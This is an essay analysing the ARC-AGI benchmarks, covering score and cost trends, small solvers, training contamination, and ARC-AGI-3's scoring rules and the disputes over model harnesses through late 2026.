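In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle. With far more computing, it scored 88%. Chollet and colleagues estimate that this second run cost $20,000 per puzzle, while Vahdati and colleagues estimate $4,500. By either estimate, it cost more than 20 times as much per puzzle as the first run, for a gain of 12 points. A version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

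The main advance of 2025 was the *refinement loop*, which proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. ARC puzzles suit this method because any rule that fails to reproduce the example outputs must be wrong. Some loops revise Python programs, and others revise rules written in English. ARC Prize (2025) reports that one loop, built by the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

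Reasoning models also check and revise their work, sometimes at unnecessary length. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize verified 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls that model's cost per puzzle negligible. OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its own table. The table below shows the cost per puzzle in brackets where available.

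| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 competition winner | 17% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 56% | 2.5% |
| o3 preview, less computing | 76% ($200) | – |
| o3 preview, more computing | 88% ($4,500 or $20,000) | – |
| NVARC, 2025 competition winner | – | 24% ($0.20) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% ($2.20) |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | – | 54% ($31) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
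| Gemini 3 Deep Think, early 2026 | 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 92.5% ("negligible") |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure | – | 95.0% |

NVARC's score is for the private set, and the scores for 2020 and 2024 are for the semi-private sets.

Vahdati and colleagues say that all types of system do two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which they attribute to a fundamental weakness in combining rules. The drops in the table vary much more. The ARChitects' score fell more than twentyfold, while Claude Opus 5's fell by only seven points. Any such weakness was therefore much smaller in the leading models of mid-2026.

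ARC Prize treats efficiency as part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. But the cost of answering a puzzle excludes the cost of training the model, including any practice on similar puzzles. Comparisons with people are also uncertain. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. Yet participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned at least $5 per solved puzzle, which is more than Claude Opus 4.5 cost per puzzle.

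### Small solvers

Several much smaller systems also solve some of the puzzles. They seem to support the idea of a compact core, but whether they do depends on what their designers built in and what the systems trained on.

| System | Size | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | The puzzle it is solving | 20% (public) | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million weights | ARC puzzles | 45% (public) | 8% |
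| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million weights | 960 puzzles | 41% (public), 32% (semi-private) | 2% (semi-private) |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million weights | ARC puzzles | 76% (public) | 17% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | No network to train | – | 13.33% (public) |

CompressARC, which trains a new network for every puzzle, applies the minimum description length principle, counting the network's weights as part of the description. Liao and Gu argue in *ARC-AGI without pretraining* that this kind of compression is enough to produce intelligent behaviour.

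At 16 bits each, CompressARC's weights take up 152 kilobytes, less than Chollet's imagined 10,000 lines of code. But the network's design contains knowledge about grids. For example, it treats a puzzle as essentially the same if two colours are swapped throughout. CompressARC shows that a small system can solve a fifth of the public puzzles without other training data, but not that it can do so without prior knowledge.

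The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted attention because its creators modelled it on the brain, with a slow planning module and a fast working module. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested whether this design explained HRM's score. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of HRM. A simple loop that fed each answer back into the model mattered more, since even one round of revision added 13 points.

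HRM also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles in its test, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, HRM's score fell only from 41% to 31%, so it had mostly learned the rules of those particular puzzles. When it answers, it receives the test grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but not the examples, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that identifier. It can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it again. As with CompressARC, whatever is general about HRM is in its training procedure.

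The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes, and improves both in up to 16 rounds. It outperforms HRM with about a quarter of the weights, but it also relies on puzzle identifiers and solves no puzzles when the identifier is blank or random.

Training can also be very cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

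Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports the best result among these small networks. The company's researchers redesigned the model around the structure of the puzzles, for example by preserving the two-dimensional layout of each grid. The company tested its own model on public puzzles, so an independent test on hidden ones would be more convincing.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. Case and Danger report that it costs $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than NVARC. The two systems combined scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that they solve partly different puzzles.

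AlexNot is the clearest case of a compact solver with extensive built-in knowledge. Hand-written knowledge may work better on puzzles its authors have seen than on new ones. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver with a purpose-built puzzle language that solved 13.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles but only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation puzzles are harder, which may explain some of the difference. AlexNot's score of 13.33% is for public puzzles, so it too may be higher than it would be on new ones.

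None of these small systems is a general problem-solver. Their success shows that solving many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles doesn't require a large network or broad knowledge, so a good score on the benchmark is weaker evidence of general intelligence. They score much lower on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that ARC-AGI-2 is harder to solve with a specialised design.

### Practice puzzles and contamination

Developers can also raise scores by training networks on more puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winning teams of 2025 needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Under Chollet's measure of intelligence, what the networks learned from these examples would count as experience.

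Chollet and colleagues think something similar has happened with commercial models, as Gemini's unprompted use of ARC's colour code suggests. They call this *knowledge overfitting*, but they also think reasoning models can adapt to problems somewhat beyond their training.

Whether such practice is cheating depends on what the test is for. Someone who thinks generality comes from broad data would expect a model to learn common concepts from many puzzles and then recombine them. Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears in the training set, so the benchmark mainly tests new combinations of familiar parts. But to measure how efficiently a system learns, we also need to know how much practice it had, which companies rarely disclose.

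*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, October 2026) tested what models learn from this kind of practice. The researchers used programs that generate many puzzles with the same rule but different colours, positions and grid sizes. They trained three language models on grids up to 15 × 15 or on grids larger than 16 × 16, then tested each model on new puzzles in both size ranges with the same rules.

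| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3 | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grids | Small grids | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Small grids | Large grids | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Large grids | Large grids | 65% | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| Large grids | Small grids | 51.4% | 36.4% | 45% |

After training on small grids, Qwen3 scored 44 points lower on large grids than on small ones. It scored 65% on large grids when it had trained on them, so they were hardly more difficult in themselves, and nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch in grid size between training and test. Large grids were much harder for T5Gemma even after it had trained on them, so the mismatch explains only about half of its loss.

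This is good evidence that these models hadn't fully separated the rules from the grids they learned them from. They had still learned something that carried over, because it is practically impossible to produce the whole grid correctly by chance. Asking for a grid can underestimate what a model has learned. In another test, Nishat and colleagues had the models write a Python function instead, and Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 59%. The models are small, with at most about 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to models that score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

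### What saturation means

Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models are real progress, but say that the models' reasoning, unlike people's, is limited by existing knowledge. They say that reaching high accuracy on the static puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem, but doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

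Critics can object that Chollet redefines the test whenever AI passes it. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that models eventually saturated the first two versions of ARC-AGI and that, if the trend continues, they will saturate the third by the end of 2026. The objection is not entirely fair to ARC-AGI-2, because Chollet and colleagues began work on it in late 2021, three years before o3's result, after brute-force search had exposed weaknesses in the original. Case and Danger add that the original benchmark was designed to detect a bare minimum of fluid intelligence, not AGI. It is therefore reasonable to give a harder test to systems that pass it.

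However, no single success can satisfy Chollet's test for AGI, because someone might still invent another task that is easy for people but hard for AI. The test also depends on what counts as easy for people. The average participant solved only about 60% of ARC-AGI-2, so leading models now do better than most individuals on puzzles that the designers describe as easy for humans.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AGI, also thinks high scores prove less than the benchmark's name suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

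The results partly support Chollet's view of how AI would improve. Larger pretrained models alone made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, and scores rose when systems began to adapt or reason at length during the test. But the highest scores now come from large pretrained models that reason in words, rather than from the compact program-synthesis systems he favours. Defenders of scaling can see these models as a version of their approach, but so can Chollet and his colleagues, who regard written reasoning as a kind of program.

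## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with small video games. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to work them out by playing.

### What the player faces

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though not every game uses every control. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and a level ends when the player reaches a winning position, but the player isn't told what that position is.

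*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities this requires: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. A game might show a white square, some grey blocks and a hollow outline. The player explores by pressing each key to see what moves. Modelling means working out, for instance, that the white square pushes any block it meets. The player then has to set a goal, perhaps by guessing that a block belongs inside the outline, and plan a route that doesn't trap the block against a wall. If filling the outline achieves nothing, the guess was wrong and the player needs another goal.

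The games draw only on core knowledge, so they contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The first level is an easy tutorial. In one public game, random play wins this level once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for competitions. The designers made the private games harder and gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. They hoped to avoid a weakness of the static puzzles, whose public and private sets were so similar that practice on one helped with the other.

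### Scoring by the number of actions

If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the April 2026 revision of the paper gives the score as

level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If an even number of them completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

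A system that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. The printed formula allows up to 1.15², or about 132%, although the text gives the maximum as 115%. The discrepancy has little effect because a game's total score cannot exceed 100%, so a bonus can only make up for slower levels.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/15, or 67%. One that passes only the tutorial, in twice the baseline number of actions, scores 1.7%, so even a very low score can reflect a little progress.

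To limit costs, the testers stop a system once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true for the level where the system is stopped, since it could have scored at most (1/5)² = 4% there, but a system that was slow to understand a game also loses the chance to do better on later levels.

### Objections to the human baseline and the squared penalty

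The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is about humans as a group, as it was for ARC-AGI-2, because a game counted as solvable if only two out of ten players solved it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Critics object that a test on which ordinary people score below 50% can't be a test of general intelligence.

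Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring formula. Suppose one player always needs half the baseline number of actions and another always needs twice the baseline. The first scores 100% and the second 25%, so they average 62.5%, although the baseline is midway between them in proportional terms. The baseline also leaves out people who failed the level, which makes it stricter than a typical person's performance. But participants earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing for saving actions, so people trying to be efficient might have set a harder standard.

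Because the penalty is squared, a system that completed every level with ten times the baseline number of actions would score 1%, barely more than one that failed them all, even if the testers let it finish. Chollet defends the formula as a way to discount brute-force attempts and reward progress on the harder levels. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that without squaring, a system that used twice as many actions as people would get half marks, which would make near-human play harder to distinguish from clumsy play. The formula is based on a standard measure from robot navigation that combines reaching the destination with the length of the route. That measure doesn't square the ratio, so it is a precedent for penalising wasted actions but not for squaring the penalty.

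### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, all four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored 0.5% or less, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The table gives later results on the semi-private games. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal prompt | 0.50% |
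| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Minimal prompt, revised | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
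| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

Even the early figures aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions a change to the default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. The last four scores come from ARC Prize's results table, which lists no harness, so it's unclear whether to compare them with Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%, which mean different things.

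In the same table, models with fairly similar scores on static puzzles differ widely on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 97.46% and 2.55%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, inferring a rule from examples isn't enough to play these games well. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because players have to complete the levels in order and wasted actions lower their scores sharply. Different harnesses may also account for some of the gap.

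TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. It also reports users' complaints that the model repeats steps in loops and stops during long tasks to ask strange questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on a broader index of AI ability, while Claude Fable 5.2, which had done slightly worse on the games, scored 65. Among top-scoring models, ARC-AGI-3 results are no longer much help in judging which is more capable at other tasks.

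### What a harness can add

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around existing models, using three public games as targets. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grids and use the controls. *ARC-AGI-3* also concludes that success with a hand-made harness doesn't carry over from familiar games to unfamiliar ones. These two games are an odd example, since neither was among the three target games. If the researchers really hadn't seen TR87, their harness carried over to one new game but not the other.

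ARC Prize never lists public-game scores on its official leaderboard. It released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, which requires no intelligence. So Nvidia's reported 100% on the public set can't be compared with the semi-private scores, however the system achieved it. The public games are also easier. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

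### Forgetting after every move

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the official harness had hidden what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, the record would hold about 42 grids, so the early levels could be gone from it before the model reached the later ones.

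OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thoughts, and *compaction* summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute is over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% isn't due only to the models.

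When GPT-6 Astra appeared, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results by reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The bottom row of the table comes from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

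| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| None | – | 96.7% | – | – |

More reasoning helped Astra a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, as we would expect if the adapter meant it no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. The bottom row is harder to explain this way, because a model set to no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve. A fuller record of the game may matter more than the retained reasoning.

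Constantin's title overstates the harness's effect. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's test and still scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol with the Standard harness. But Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% changes both the model and the harness.

What the harness stores determines whether memory is part of the core or only an aid to it. If a person forgot every thought after each move, we would blame their poor play on amnesia, not weak reasoning. A harness that saves the model's reasoning adds no knowledge of the game that the model didn't work out itself, but a hand-made strategy adds the programmer's thinking. Chollet's formal definition has the learner update itself after each response, so deleting its conclusions changes the learner being tested.

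Deciding what to remember, unlike storing it, requires some understanding of the game. Under the Standard harness, the model makes that decision when it writes its notes. Compaction partly removes the need for it by summarising the whole record. Storage therefore looks like an aid, while the ability to pick out what matters looks like part of the core. Astra's scores show that it can learn these games when it has a good memory (99.9%) but is less good at managing a poor one (62.7%).

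### Short descriptions from a large model

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while participants in the human study earned roughly $20 for each game they completed.

Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, according to ARC Prize's analysis of its play. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. For the imagined game with the blocks, Astra might write that key 2 moves W right, that W pushes B, and that the level ends when B is in O.

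A hundred grids of 4,096 cells, at four bits a cell, contain about 1.6 million bits, while 500 characters of rules take up about 4,000, roughly 400 times fewer. Astra's approach roughly matched the minimum description length principle and what Chollet hopes to achieve with program synthesis. Astra also stated general rules and then used them to act, which the network trained on planetary orbits apparently did not do.

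This is evidence for a compact core in the sense of a single process. The private games are designed to differ from one another, yet Astra approached them in a similar way, describing each game and using the description to plan. In Thane Ruthenis's account, general intelligence requires this combination, although he doubted that language models had it.

Astra's compact notes aren't evidence that the process that wrote them is small. A designer wrote each game as a program, so its rules already had a short description. We still need to explain how Astra found it. A very large network might find it by drawing on thousands of patterns learned from other games, computer code and puzzles. CompressARC, by contrast, is a small solver with a short training procedure, but it can't do anything like what Astra did.

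The observation also rests on what Astra wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer. Researchers could test whether the shorthand matters by deleting or corrupting it during a game. They could test whether the process is small by trying to train a much smaller network to write equally good descriptions of games it has never seen. ARC Prize's results aren't encouraging so far, since Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, both from smaller model lines, scored under 3%.

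### Did the models practise?

Training on similar games could also explain the rise. ARC Prize anticipated this and called it *domain-specific overfitting*. A developer could generate thousands of practice games, as with the static puzzles, and reward a model for winning in few actions. ARC Prize aims to discount such gains on its official leaderboard "to the extent possible", which implies that it can't always detect them.

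OpenAI's best score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and by mid-November Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%. These rapid gains may reflect preparation for the format, which developers had been able to study since a preview in July 2025. But better general training, longer memory and improved harnesses could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from a high score which of these was responsible.

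Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize takes the favourable view, calling Astra a meaningful step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. He had access to detailed results that outsiders lack, but his statement appeared on OpenAI's launch page, which was unlikely to include doubts. The best evidence for his view is that the private games have largely different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on close copies of the public games shouldn't have been enough to do well on the private ones.

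Practice on a wide variety of invented games might teach a model general skills in exploring, guessing goals and testing rules. Whether that would count for or against the model's intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, as it did with the static puzzles. Researchers could test the generalisation claim by training two copies of a model, one with such games and one without, and comparing them on the private set. If only the first did well, the data would explain more of the result than any core the two copies share.

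Another check would be to change the form of the task. A model that had learned to investigate unfamiliar systems should also cope with, say, an unknown laboratory instrument or a text-only world with strange rules. If it had mainly learned how small grid games tend to work, it should do much worse on these tasks than on the games, while people new to both should not.

### The open competition and a fourth version

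ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't qualify, because entrants must publish their solutions and run them within fixed computing limits. Submissions closed on 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize is due to announce the results on 4 December.

These entries may be better evidence about compactness than the commercial scores, since anyone will be able to inspect a winning system's size, built-in knowledge and training data. A small system has already had some success. The winner of the 2025 preview competition used a four-layer network that learned during play which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, well above what leading language models scored at the 2026 launch, though on different games. It relied on efficient exploration to reach a win by chance, which didn't require understanding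 the goal.

ARC Prize says saturating ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove AGI, because the games are a limited test in closed environments. It also says the gap between AI and human learning shifts as systems improve, so the benchmark needs new versions. By that reasoning, ARC Prize needs an ARC-AGI-4 after the scores of late 2026, provided its designers can still find something new that people learn more efficiently than these models do.
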